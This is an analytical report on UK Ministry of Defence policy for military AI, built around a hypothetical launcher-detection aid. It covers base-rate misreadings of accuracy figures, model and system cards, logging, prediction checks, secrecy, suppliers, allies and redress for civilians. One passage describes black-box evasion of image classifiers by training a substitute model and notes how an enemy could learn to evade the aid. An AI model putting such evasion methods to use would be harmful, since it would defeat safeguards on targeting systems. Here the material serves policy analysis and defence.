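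The system in that example is attractive partly because it would free several staff officers' posts. But a commander would normally ask staff officers whether the data on civilians were reliable, so a headquarters that removes them has to make sure someone else can answer.

The card on roles does not include legal advisers. AI Knowledge Tree's *What legal considerations must I be aware of* covers when others should consult a lawyer: at the start of a project, when new risks arise and when something significant changes. It does not cover what the lawyer needs to know about the system. JSP 936 requires teams to take legal advice and to tell the relevant people about any controls that keep a system lawful, but it does not cover what the team should tell the lawyer either. A lawyer advising on a strike needs to hear from the team, above all, how far a flag can be relied on and what the analyst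 has already checked.

### Who decides that this is enough

JSP 936 requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major organisation to set up suitable roles with defined responsibilities and competencies. It also requires leaders at every level to ensure that their staff stay competent, and anyone who is not yet competent must have training and supervision until they are. If a system moves from developers to an operational command, the senior officer of the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk.

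Organisations have few standards to assess people against, because the ministry had not set competency profiles for AI-specific roles when it published the directive in November 2024. It argued that most of these roles already existed and might only need reassessment. That is reasonable for an imagery analyst, whose main skill is still reading imagery, but it leaves each organisation to decide what the analyst should know about the AI aid.

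These duties all concern individual competence, and none requires anyone to compare what the engineer, the analyst and the commander believe about the same system. The closest rule covers training in which people and an AI learn from each other's behaviour, and it requires someone to provide assurance of how each team behaves overall. For the launcher aid, the official who accepts its risk is probably the best person to compare their beliefs, since the aid's risk rating may already assume that its users understand it.

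### One number with two meanings

Suppose that, according to its model card (a short document on a model's purpose, performance and limits), the aid finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. The engineer tells the commander that the aid is "95%". The commander takes this to mean that 95% of the objects it flags are launchers.

In the test set, one object in five was a launcher. In the field, the figure is one in a hundred. If the aid is just as good at its job in both places, 10,000 objects give these results:

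| | Test set | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 2,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Launchers flagged (95%) | 1,900 | 95 |
| Other objects flagged (2%) | 160 | 198 |
| All flags | 2,060 | 293 |
| Share of flags that are launchers | 92% | 32% |
| Share of all objects sorted correctly | 97.4% | 98.0% |

In the test, 92% of flags were right, so the commander's mistake would have been almost harmless there. In the field, only 32% are right. The proportion falls because there are far more lorries in the field, not because the aid has become worse. The 2% of lorries it wrongly flags outnumber the 95% of the few launchers it correctly flags.

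The general formula, in which *b* is the share of objects that are launchers, is

share of flags that are right = 0.95*b* / [0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)]

When *b* is about 2%, half of the flags are right. If only one object in a thousand is a launcher, fewer than one flag in twenty is right.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because it rises slightly, from 97.4% to 98.0%, while the flags become much less reliable. An aid that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in the field.

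The engineers had good reason to put so many launchers in the test set, because with the natural mixture they would have needed 200,000 objects to include 2,000 launchers. The ministry also recommends that training, test and verification data taken from one dataset keep the characteristics of the original, so any surplus of launchers meant for training will carry over into the tests. The directive requires teams to set out how the training and test data are distributed, so somebody has the figure of one in five, but it may be in a requirements document that commanders won't read.

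The engineer and the commander now understand the same number differently. The engineer means that the model flags 95% of launchers, while the commander thinks that 95% of flags are launchers. They would not discover this by talking, because each would say "95%" and the other would agree. Sharing the same model card would not help either, since the card is correct and the commander could misread it in the same way. They will notice the difference only when the commander acts on ten flags and finds three launchers.

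One sentence can repair it:

*Over this valley, where we think about one object in a hundred is a launcher, only about one flag in three will be right, and the aid will still miss about five launchers in every hundred.*

The sentence gives the commander the answer rather than the figures needed to calculate it. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors solved 10% of them when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as counts of patients. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so it is safer to do the calculation for the reader.

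The engineer and intelligence staff have to write this sentence together, because the engineer knows the 95% and 2% figures but only intelligence staff can estimate how common launchers are in the valley. The sentence includes their estimate because it may be poor. If one in fifty objects is a launcher, about half of the flags will be right, but if one in two hundred is, fewer than one in five will be. The sentence also stops being true when the unit leaves the valley, because the estimate applies only there.

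The commander could still misunderstand the figure for flags, because commanders mostly receive reports, not flags. If the analyst accepts 90 of the 95 correct flags and rejects 178 of the 198 wrong ones, the commander receives 110 reports, of which 82% are right. The unit then misses ten launchers instead of five. A commander who applied the figure for flags to these reports would ignore good intelligence.

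### Cards, limits and scores

The ministry's Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026, with templates for documents that might carry such a sentence. Whittaker describes the handbook in *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. Its model cards are short "living documents" on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. Teams also need data cards and system cards, because model cards alone are not enough. A system card records the risks and surroundings of the whole system, and is meant to be a "single source of truth". CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, had already included a system card template in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024).

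The repaired sentence belongs on the system card because it depends on where people use the aid. The model card can stay the same everywhere, but somebody has to rewrite the system card for each new area. That person also has to make sure the sentence reaches people who don't read system cards, perhaps by putting it at the top of the analyst's screen and in the commander's briefing.

The handbook divides the people involved in a project into Business, Technical and User groups and recommends including all three, so that people test a system from both technical and operational perspectives. This would help with the launcher aid, since an analyst who saw the test set would probably ask why it contained so many launchers. However, the handbook's part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote, so it could not yet provide the information for the legal adviser's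 row.

Some teams were already writing for non-specialists by 2024, when the IT company Kainos described ethics workshops it had run with the ministry's science laboratory. Data scientists, designers and testers met military experts at the start of a project and again later. Considering the Understanding principle led the teams to write model cards, explanations of the data and "trust statements" that people without AI expertise could follow. Kainos acknowledges that teams have to repeat the work when new uses appear or when the system becomes part of a larger one. It doesn't report whether anyone checked what the non-experts had understood, which matters because readers can follow a statement and still misinterpret it, as the commander in the example could with "95%".

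Engineers and analysts may also describe the same limit of use differently. An engineer's "below 50 lux" is exact, but an analyst can act on "stop when the drone's lights come on". The limits for the launcher aid should also include how common launchers are, because the aid can be used in daylight, over farmland and at the right height and still produce a long series of false alarms if the area has hardly any launchers.

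The score beside the box is a third way to tell people how far to rely on the aid, but its meaning also depends on how common launchers are. Suppose nine in ten test flags with a score of 0.9 were launchers, so the analysts learned to read 0.9 as a 90% chance. If launchers then go from one in five objects to one in a hundred, the odds that a flag is right are divided by about 25. Odds of nine to one fall to about 0.36 to one, so a score of 0.9 now means a chance of about 27%, and a score of 0.99 means about 80%. Engineers can correct the scores for the new mixture with one line of code, but only if someone tells them it has changed. The same correction would be wrong for a unit using the software in another valley with a different mixture.

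### Training, rehearsals and logs

Engineers, operators and commanders need different training, but they should do some of it together. The ministry wants users, including those who decide whether to employ an AI system, to learn how it behaves and how far to trust it in different conditions. It calls for scenarios with difficult cases that put both the people and the system under pressure and make the people go back to working without the system. The guide for NATO commanders by Chochtoulas and colleagues covers what AI can do and its risks. It is sensible preparation for such scenarios, but a general guide cannot contain the figures for a particular aid in a particular place.

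In a rehearsal for the launcher aid, the unit could run a morning's footage with a realistic mix of vehicles. The commander would see about thirty flags and learn that about twenty were lorries, which is easier to remember than a percentage. The people running the exercise could then add cloud and watch whether the analyst stopped using the aid, whether the supervisor told the commander, and whether anyone knew how to reach an engineer. Learning about each other's jobs may also help. In 2002 Michelle Marks and colleagues found that teams whose members had done this developed more similar mental models.

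Logs are needed because people forget, and because one flag can end up in several reports. Suppose the analyst reports a flagged launcher, and a language model includes the report in an evening summary. The next day the commander has two documents that mention a launcher near the same bridge and may take the second as confirmation of the first. A log of which AI outputs contributed to which documents would show that both came from one flag. The ministry's ethics panel discussed similar records.

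A useful log entry would contain the image, the model version, the score, the analyst's decision, any other evidence and, if it is ever known, what the object was. Once enough outcomes are known, the unit can count how many flags were right and correct the estimate of one in three. It should also check a sample of the images without flags, since a log of flags leaves out the launchers that the aid missed.

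JSP 936 already contains parts of this. Documents made with the help of AI must disclose it, and where AI advises an operator, teams should identify other sources of information and their origins. Practice may be looser. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, from a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Writing policy papers is very different from targeting, and a local log can work well without a central one. But people can more easily form the habit of recording what came from AI if the whole organisation does it.

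### What the senior officers reported

In its October 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence summarised statements by the Responsible AI Senior Officers of 17 defence organisations. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had working-level Responsible AI Officers who, like safety officers, pass on guidance, report incidents and can take problems to the senior officer. An analyst worried about the launcher aid would know to ask one of these officers. Organisations can also use model cards and supplier questionnaires when they buy AI.

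The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, who would have to notice, for example, that a test set contains twenty times too many launchers. The Pentagon has the same difficulty. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that its office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

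The ministry also acknowledged that turning its policy into guidance for particular uses and operational settings "remains an ongoing task". The commander's mistake about the 95% arises in a particular use and setting, so a course on AI ethics or a better statement of the principles would probably not prevent it.

The report is limited as evidence because it summarises what the organisations wrote about themselves. It shows that they have appointed people, written guidance and started courses, but it does not measure what analysts or commanders understood about any system after taking a course. This may be partly because the work was less than a year old, but another year of the same statements would not provide that measure, since an organisation can double the number of courses without checking whether anyone misreads a model card.

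### Checking understanding by prediction

Engineers, operators and commanders can directly test whether they share an understanding of a system by each predicting what it will do on cases that nobody in the exercise has seen, then comparing their predictions with the results and with each other. This fits what the ministry already wants. AI Knowledge Tree's *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems* distinguishes trust based on a system's predictable behaviour from trust based on knowing its values and dispositions. Trust in a frozen aid that draws boxes mostly needs to be of the first kind, and people who trust it for that reason ought to be able to predict what it will do.

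The engineer, the analyst and the commander would write down their answers separately. Testers would then run the aid on new images whose contents they know. With invented answers, the result might be:

| Question | Engineer | Analyst | Commander | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 flags over this valley, how many will be launchers? | 92 | 35 | 95 | 32 |
| Of 100 launchers in daylight, how many will the aid find? | 95 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
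| Of 100 launchers at dusk, how many will it find? | 60 | 70 | 95 | 58 |
| Of 100 timber lorries, how many will it flag? | 5 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Average error | 21 | 6 | 32 | |

The engineer and the commander agree most closely, differing by about 10 on average, but both are badly wrong about the flags. If the testers had measured only agreement, they would have singled out the analyst as the outlier. They therefore have to score accuracy and agreement separately, as Lim and Klein did with the military teams. The answers also show who should talk to whom, because the engineer knows about dusk from the tests, the analyst knows about timber lorries from experience, and the commander knows about neither and has applied the headline figure to everything.

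The questions should fit each person's role. A commander has no reason to predict whether a particular picture will be flagged, while an analyst might well make that prediction for fifty pictures. Everyone should answer the few questions where differing answers would lead people to act at cross purposes, such as what share of flags is right. The owner of the risk should set the acceptable margin of error before seeing any answers, and should not make it too narrow. If one object in a hundred is a launcher, testers need about 3,400 objects to obtain 100 flags, and even then chance can move the result by about nine percentage points either way, so the analyst's answer of 35 is close enough to count as correct.

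A unit without time for this can start with one question from the ministry's risk assessment material, reproduced by AI Knowledge Tree, about how a system might fail and what the likely consequences would be. If the engineer, the analyst and the commander answer it separately and then read each other's answers, at least one answer will probably surprise them within ten minutes. They won't find mistakes they all share, because they have no results from the aid to check their answers against.

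The most serious objection is that predicting a system and using it well are different skills, as the experiments with New York flats showed. A good score in the prediction check therefore does not prove that the analyst will reject a wrong flag at the end of a long shift, and a unit still needs exercises with known lorries in the queue. A bad score is more informative, because a commander who expects 95 launchers in 100 flags, when there will be 32, will misjudge reports however carefully he or she reads them.

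People can also memorise the answers, so each check needs new cases, and it has to be repeated when the model or the area changes. The ministry already requires developers to involve users in testing after retraining, and adding the prediction check would show whether the users' knowledge is still correct. If it is not, the commander might do better to keep the old version, even if it is less accurate, until the analysts understand the new one.

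## Shared understanding with suppliers, allies and the public under secrecy

The engineer, the analyst and the commander can compare their predictions about the launcher aid because all three have clearance to see the results. Most other people do not, yet the UK Ministry of Defence extends its Understanding principle to commercial suppliers, allied forces and civilians, and says that "public consent and collaboration" depend on shared understanding. Perhaps nobody can tell why the aid flagged a particular lorry, but its error rates are easy to understand, and an official can still choose not to publish them.

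The ministry's claim about consent is doubtful as a description of how voters behave. British governments have kept a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol since 1969 without disclosing where it is, and voters have largely accepted this. The claim is more convincing as an account of what makes consent meaningful. A patient can consent to an operation without understanding how the surgery is done, but has to know what it is for and what could go wrong. People who have never heard of the launcher aid haven't consented to it. At most, they have agreed to let the ministry decide, and even that agreement means little unless they know roughly how it decides.

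### What each reason for secrecy covers

JSP 936 allows teams to withhold information for "well-founded reasons", and mentions security, privacy and intellectual property. Security is really two reasons, because protecting a system from evasion is different from protecting intelligence sources. Each reason covers some facts and leaves others exposed:

| Reason for withholding | What it covers | What it does not cover |
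|---|---|---|
| An enemy could learn to evade the aid | The parameters, the camouflage that the aid misses, the exact limits of its tested conditions | That analysts use such an aid and check its flags |
| Intelligence sources | The quality of secret imagery, images from an ally, where the drones fly | Who approved the aid, and after what kind of testing |
| Privacy | Faces and number plates in the footage, analysts' names | Overall error rates |
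| The supplier's property | Code, parameters, training methods | The ministry's own rules for using the aid |

The danger of evasion is the best of these reasons, but how much secrecy it justifies depends on how detailed the information is. An enemy who learns that the aid misses five launchers in a hundred doesn't know how to evade it, but one who learns that it misses 42 in a hundred at dusk will move launchers at dusk. So the ministry could often publish the overall miss rate and keep the breakdown secret.

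Secrecy also protects a model less than it may seem to. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled commercial image classifiers without seeing their parameters. They trained a substitute model on the labels the classifiers returned, then used images that fooled the substitute to fool the classifiers. An enemy cannot send pictures to the launcher aid and read its answers, but can train a similar network and observe which launchers survive. Keeping the parameters secret probably delays attacks, and the ministry should use that time to fix the model's weaknesses.

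To protect sources, the UK Ministry of Defence gives any model trained on classified data at least the same classification as the data. This is sensible because people can sometimes recover training data from a model. But the rest of the project's file need not be equally secret, since some details, such as the name of the committee that approved the aid, reveal nothing about a source such as a satellite.

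Officials may also keep information secret to avoid embarrassment, though nobody lists this as a reason. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers. The judges did not read the report, and no other outsider had checked the air force's claim that it contained secrets. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and very little that looked secret. A later court declined to call the original claim a fraud, because details of the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time.

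### The three things that should be open

The ministry promised to be as transparent as possible about what its systems do, how it intends to use them and its processes for ensuring good outcomes. The four reasons apply much more to some of these than to others.

A defence ministry can usually describe what a system does in general terms. An enemy would learn little from "It marks possible missile launchers in drone images for an analyst", since any enemy would already assume as much. Sometimes, though, even a general description would reveal a secret, such as the existence of a new kind of sensor. With its briefing series *Killing by Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK published a list of 26 British military AI programmes, which it believes to be the first such list. Britain's Ministry of Defence refused to give details of three Royal Air Force programmes on the list, Deep Thought, Omnia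 and Organon. Outsiders cannot tell whether that refusal is justified.

Some details of the aid's intended use are safer to publish than others. Publishing the heights and hours at which it works would help an enemy. An enemy would gain much less from learning whether a commander may order a strike on the basis of a flag alone, which is what citizens would most want to know.

The case for secrecy is weakest for processes. Each year the ministry could publish how many AI projects it placed in each category of ethical risk, how many it sent back for changes and how many it stopped. Nobody could use those figures to hide a launcher, and they would show whether any project ever fails review, which readers cannot learn from the text of a directive.

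### What a ministry needs from its supplier

A supplier initially knows more than the ministry about the model but less about the war in which it will be used. JSP 936 treats sharing this knowledge as a two-way exchange. Suppliers who are new to defence must learn about its security rules, its policies and, where appropriate, the operations in which people will use their product. For example, the makers of the launcher aid cannot correct its scores for a valley unless someone tells them that only one in a hundred objects there is a launcher.

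In the other direction, the ministry demands the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, and warns its teams that they may have to make up for gaps in a supplier's evidence. Paragraphs 200 to 203 cover what to ask for:

- evidence that the supplier has the people, processes and experience for a product of this risk (must)
- a convincing argument that third-party software has not weakened confidence in the result (must)
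- the documented origin of all data used in training and testing (must)
- access to data and algorithms as well as models over the product's life, with clear ownership (should)
- contract terms that deal with people's need to understand the AI (should)

The rule about data is hard to meet because developers often start an image model from a network that someone else trained on more than a million photographs from the web, and few could document where each photograph came from. Most makers of large language models don't disclose their training data at all. Read literally, paragraph 202 would exclude nearly all such models unless a team used the directive's tailoring provisions. The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems had warned in 2023 that third-party models might come without inspectable training data.

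A supplier can, by contrast, grant access, but the directive only recommends it. A ministry has most of its bargaining power before it signs a contract, so a team that leaves access out of the contract may find it expensive or impossible to get later.

Not all access is equally useful. To check whether the launcher aid relies on sandy ground, engineers only have to run it on altered pictures as often as they like. Heat maps that measure the sensitivity of each pixel usually require the parameters as well. Neither check requires the supplier's training code. A supplier could therefore keep most of its trade secrets and still give the ministry:

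- unlimited runs on test images that the supplier never sees
- the mix of images used in training, including the share of launchers
- every known error, including those that other customers have reported
- notice of each new version, and the right to keep the old one
- the right to show all of this to an investigator

Legal knowledge is also divided between government and industry. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, ask what role each should have. JSP 936 requires developers to take their own legal advice about how they develop a product, including its data. They can hardly take advice on its use, because only the ministry knows what a commander will do with a flag.

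### When the supplier cannot explain the model either

A supplier may be unwilling or unable to explain its model, and a buyer may not be able to tell which from a meeting. Better terms may persuade an unwilling supplier, but no contract can obtain an explanation that the supplier does not have. A clause that demands a reason for every flag could even do harm, because the supplier could comply by attaching a heat map that would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. The analyst would then have a misleading picture and still no explanation for the flag.

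JSP 936 calls for "alternative strategies" when full visibility is impossible. For the launcher aid, the ministry could run its own tests, restrict the aid to the ground those tests covered, require confirmation from a second source before anyone acts on a flag, and make the supplier pay if the miss rate is higher than promised. If too much uncertainty remains, the ministry must not adopt the aid.

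All of this requires specialists, and the ministry lacks them. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (CSIS, 2026) recommends growing a market of trusted suppliers and assurance providers. An outside firm could supply the skills, but it would need the same access to the model and should not depend on the model's supplier for future work. The ministry is also trying to adopt AI faster. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), a new taskforce has £100 million for this purpose, and ministers have exempted it from "standard financial and procedural controls". If these include the checks on suppliers, the taskforce will buy models with less evidence than JSP 936 requires.

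Even a good contract is of little use if the people who rely on the product don't know its terms. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. According to Drone Wars UK's summary of a Bloomberg News investigation, anonymous sources said that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, the targeting system supplied by the American company Palantir, to flag out-of-date intelligence. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

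If both accounts are right, some users were relying on a check that the supplier had not agreed to make. An old entry in a target list could have led to the same strike without any AI. The Pentagon had published no findings more than six months later. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, so the check was at least technically possible.

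### What one ally must show another

Allies can share a model or only its outputs, and JSP 936 covers both, though most of its rules on sharing concern the model. When British forces use another country's AI or data, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and someone must provide a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer "should" be satisfied only "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The weaker requirement is understandable, because Britain can refuse to use a foreign model but can't supervise how a partner uses one it has shared.

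Allies will more often send a report than a model. Suppose an allied headquarters tells a British commander that there is a launcher near a bridge. Before acting, the commander needs to know whether AI contributed to the report, what a person checked afterwards, how often such reports have been right in that area, and whether this one is independent of the intelligence the British already have.

The launcher aid shows how much independence matters. It flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other objects, so a flag multiplies the odds that an object is a launcher by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. If one object in a hundred is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99:

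- After one flag, the odds are 47.5 to 99, a probability of 32%.
- After a second, independent flag from an equally good system, they are 47.5 × 47.5 to 99, a probability of 96%.
- If the second flag comes from the same model and the same footage, the probability is still 32%.

A commander who mistakes the last case for the second will be nearly certain of something that is probably false. This mistake becomes easier as allies buy the same products, and NATO itself has bought a version of Maven. Two allies may also use the same model on different footage, and both will then misidentify the same timber lorry.

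An ally can share these facts without revealing its sensors. Intelligence services have long graded reports with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility, so a recipient can weigh a report without learning who supplied it. A similar grade for AI could include the share of correct reports in the area, the last human check and a code for the model. The code need not name the model, since it only has to match when two allies use the same one.

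Common principles do not supply these facts. The ministry describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and members of its ethics panel wanted the new policy to emphasise how well the two work together. But two countries can share a principle of understanding while their models have very different error rates over the same valley. The certification standard that NATO's review board is developing would show that an ally had followed a sound process. That would help a procurement official decide whether to accept the ally's model, but it would be much less useful to a commander with ten minutes to judge one report. JSP 936 calls ethical and technical interoperability "a live discussion".

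Allies also have different legal obligations. Britain, for example, has ratified the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States has not. A target approved by an American lawyer therefore still needs a British decision. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026) warns European forces to balance the speed of digital targeting with legal and ethical safeguards. Checking an ally's reports takes time, so these forces will be tempted to do less of it.

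In June 2015, in a case that did not involve AI, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. An independent Dutch commission found in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American intelligence. The Dutch government was answerable for the bombing but knew too little about how its ally had chosen the target. If the Americans had used an AI system, the Dutch would have known even less about how that choice was made.

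### What Parliament and citizens can learn

In December 2023 the Lords committee concluded that it had not yet found transparency and challenge to be central to the government's approach, and warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". The Ministry of Defence's reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), accepted some of the committee's requests and deflected others.

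| What the committee wanted | How the government replied |
|---|---|
| Annual figures for defence spending on AI | Reliable figures would be "extremely challenging", because AI is part of larger programmes, but the ministry was looking for a better method |
| Enough information for Parliament to scrutinise policy | Agreed, with closed briefings and "appropriate mechanisms" for classified programmes |
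| Engagement with the public on autonomous weapons | The ministry talks to experts and attends events, but consulting or polling the public at large is not widespread practice |
| Proof that legal reviews of AI weapons work | A description of the process, and a reminder of the private briefings |
| Publication of the ethics panel's terms, membership, agendas and minutes | Agreed, except that the reply did not mention agendas |
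| An annual transparency report | The ministry was examining options |

The reply about engagement is hard to reconcile with the claim that public consent depends on understanding. A ministry that rarely consults or polls the public has little way to learn what people understand or whether they consent. The ministry did cite a government survey of attitudes to data and AI, but general attitudes to AI are poor evidence of what people think about its use in targeting.

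The ministry has become more open since then, apparently because of outside pressure. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported that independent members of the ethics panel had repeatedly pressed for openness while the ministry refused to publish the panel's terms, minutes and reports. Drone Wars UK obtained some of the papers through a freedom of information request and published them. The ministry now publishes the minutes and has also published JSP 936 and the senior officers' report.

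Nearly all of this new material describes processes. A citizen can find out which official approves a system with a severe risk rating, but not whether any system has ever received one. Parliament can learn more in closed briefings, but members can't repeat what they hear there, and the ministry decides what counts as "suitable information".

Critics doubt that scrutiny is keeping up with the UK's plans for military AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, observe that the new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, published in October by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, worries about human control because of secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. In 2025, Iain Overton told the Morning Star that the "digital targeting web", a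 £1 billion plan to link sensors and weapons, risked "sidelining public debate and democratic oversight".

The ministry says the UK is "a leading nation in terms of transparency" about its approach to military AI, and that humans remain accountable for every use of force. Both sides may be right about openness, since Britain has published an unusually detailed directive but very little about how any particular system performs.

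Some information is missing because the ministry never collected it, not because it is secret. The ministry keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents, as Thomas reported in November 2026. The Freedom of Information Act gives people a right only to information that a public body has recorded, so the ministry does not have to compile what it never collected. The ministry has similar difficulty stating what it spends on AI, which it compared to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. The comparison is fair for spending, but counting systems is easier, as the Pentagon showed when it reported 378 uses of AI. If nobody in the ministry keeps such a count, neither ministers nor the public have one.

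### What people harmed by a strike are owed

Suppose a commander acts on a mistaken alert from the launcher aid and kills a lorry driver. The driver's family never consented to the aid's use, and British voters cannot consent on their behalf. The ministry's first principle requires respect for everyone its AI affects, including civilians and "targets of military action". JSP 936 also requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being. However, its public version refers readers to an unnamed internal policy, which staff can presumably find but the driver's family cannot.

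The family would probably want to know who carried out the strike, why, whether anyone made a mistake, and what would happen now. An account of the network's calculations would answer none of these questions. A useful answer might be that the aid flagged the lorry, the analyst mistook its load for a missile tube, and the commander ordered the strike without waiting for a second drone, wrongly believing that 95% of the aid's flags were right. That answer depends much more on traceability than on explainability, because the ministry could give it from its logs even if nobody ever found out what in the image triggered the flag.

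The four reasons for secrecy do not cover most of that answer. The ministry could leave out the type of camera and the height of the drone without changing the account. The hardest decision is whether to disclose that the aid mistakes timber lorries for launchers, since this could help lorry drivers stay alive but also help an enemy use decoys. If the ministry fixes the fault or stops using the aid near timber yards, it has less reason to keep the fault secret.

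The law guarantees less than this. Under the first Additional Protocol, a state that breaks the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it, but individuals generally cannot bring claims directly under the Protocol, and a reasonable mistake may not break any rule. European human rights law sometimes requires an investigation. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, which a German colonel had ordered partly on an informer's word. The court found Germany's investigation adequate. So in some circumstances a family may have a right to an effective investigation, but not to the explanation they want.

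If the ministry does not record a civilian death, no one can explain it. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. For years the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in which it used thousands of bombs and missiles. The true number is unknown, but a force that rarely looks for civilian deaths will find few. Its engineers will also lose the evidence they most need, because a lorry misidentified as a launcher will stay in the log as a launcher.

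### Whether a cleared outsider can stand in for the public

Giving an independent reviewer access to secrets seems to offer a solution, because someone outside the ministry could see the launcher aid's weaknesses without their being made public. In its 2024 reply, the Ministry of Defence said it was examining how far "an independent expert function could consider sensitive Defence use cases".

The ethics panel was not such a reviewer. The Ministry of Defence appointed its members, a senior official chaired it, and the ministry describes it as advisory, with no decision-making authority. At its December 2025 meeting, the first since February, members asked to meet more often. Drone Wars UK reports that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. It will matter whether the new group can see secret test results and publish its disagreements.

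Britain's review of surveillance powers is a better model. In 2016 David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed four powers to collect data in bulk. A small team with security clearance studied dozens of secret cases. Anderson's public report found a proven operational case for three of the powers and a weaker one for the fourth. It also recommended a standing panel of technical experts, which Parliament then created. Readers could not see the secret evidence, but they could read Anderson's conclusions and reasons and hold him to account for them.

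Unlike a member of the public, a reviewer of military AI could compare the ministry's published error rate with the test records, ask whether each fact in a secret file needed protection, and look into a programme such as Organon. To deserve trust, the reviewer would have to choose which cases to examine, employ people who can test a model, and decide what to publish, with the ministry able to remove only specific secrets. If officials selected everything the reviewer saw, the review would mostly just make them look more credible. Even an honest ministry may fail to find evidence it holds. Soon after the Dutch commission on Hawija reported, the Dutch defence ministry came across video of the strike that it had believed lost.

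This arrangement is probably better than publication for the model's weaknesses and the sources of its images, since a competent reviewer would understand them and an enemy would not see them. It works less well for the three things the ministry promised to be open about. A reviewer can confirm that the ministry follows its rule on when a flag may lead to a strike, but whether the rule is acceptable is a political question that voters can't answer without knowing the rule.

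A reviewer could also help the driver's family. The ministry would still have to give them an account of the strike, but it could remove details of the camera and the flight height. The reviewer would read the logs and confirm that the account was true and left out nothing important, which would give the family some reason to believe it.
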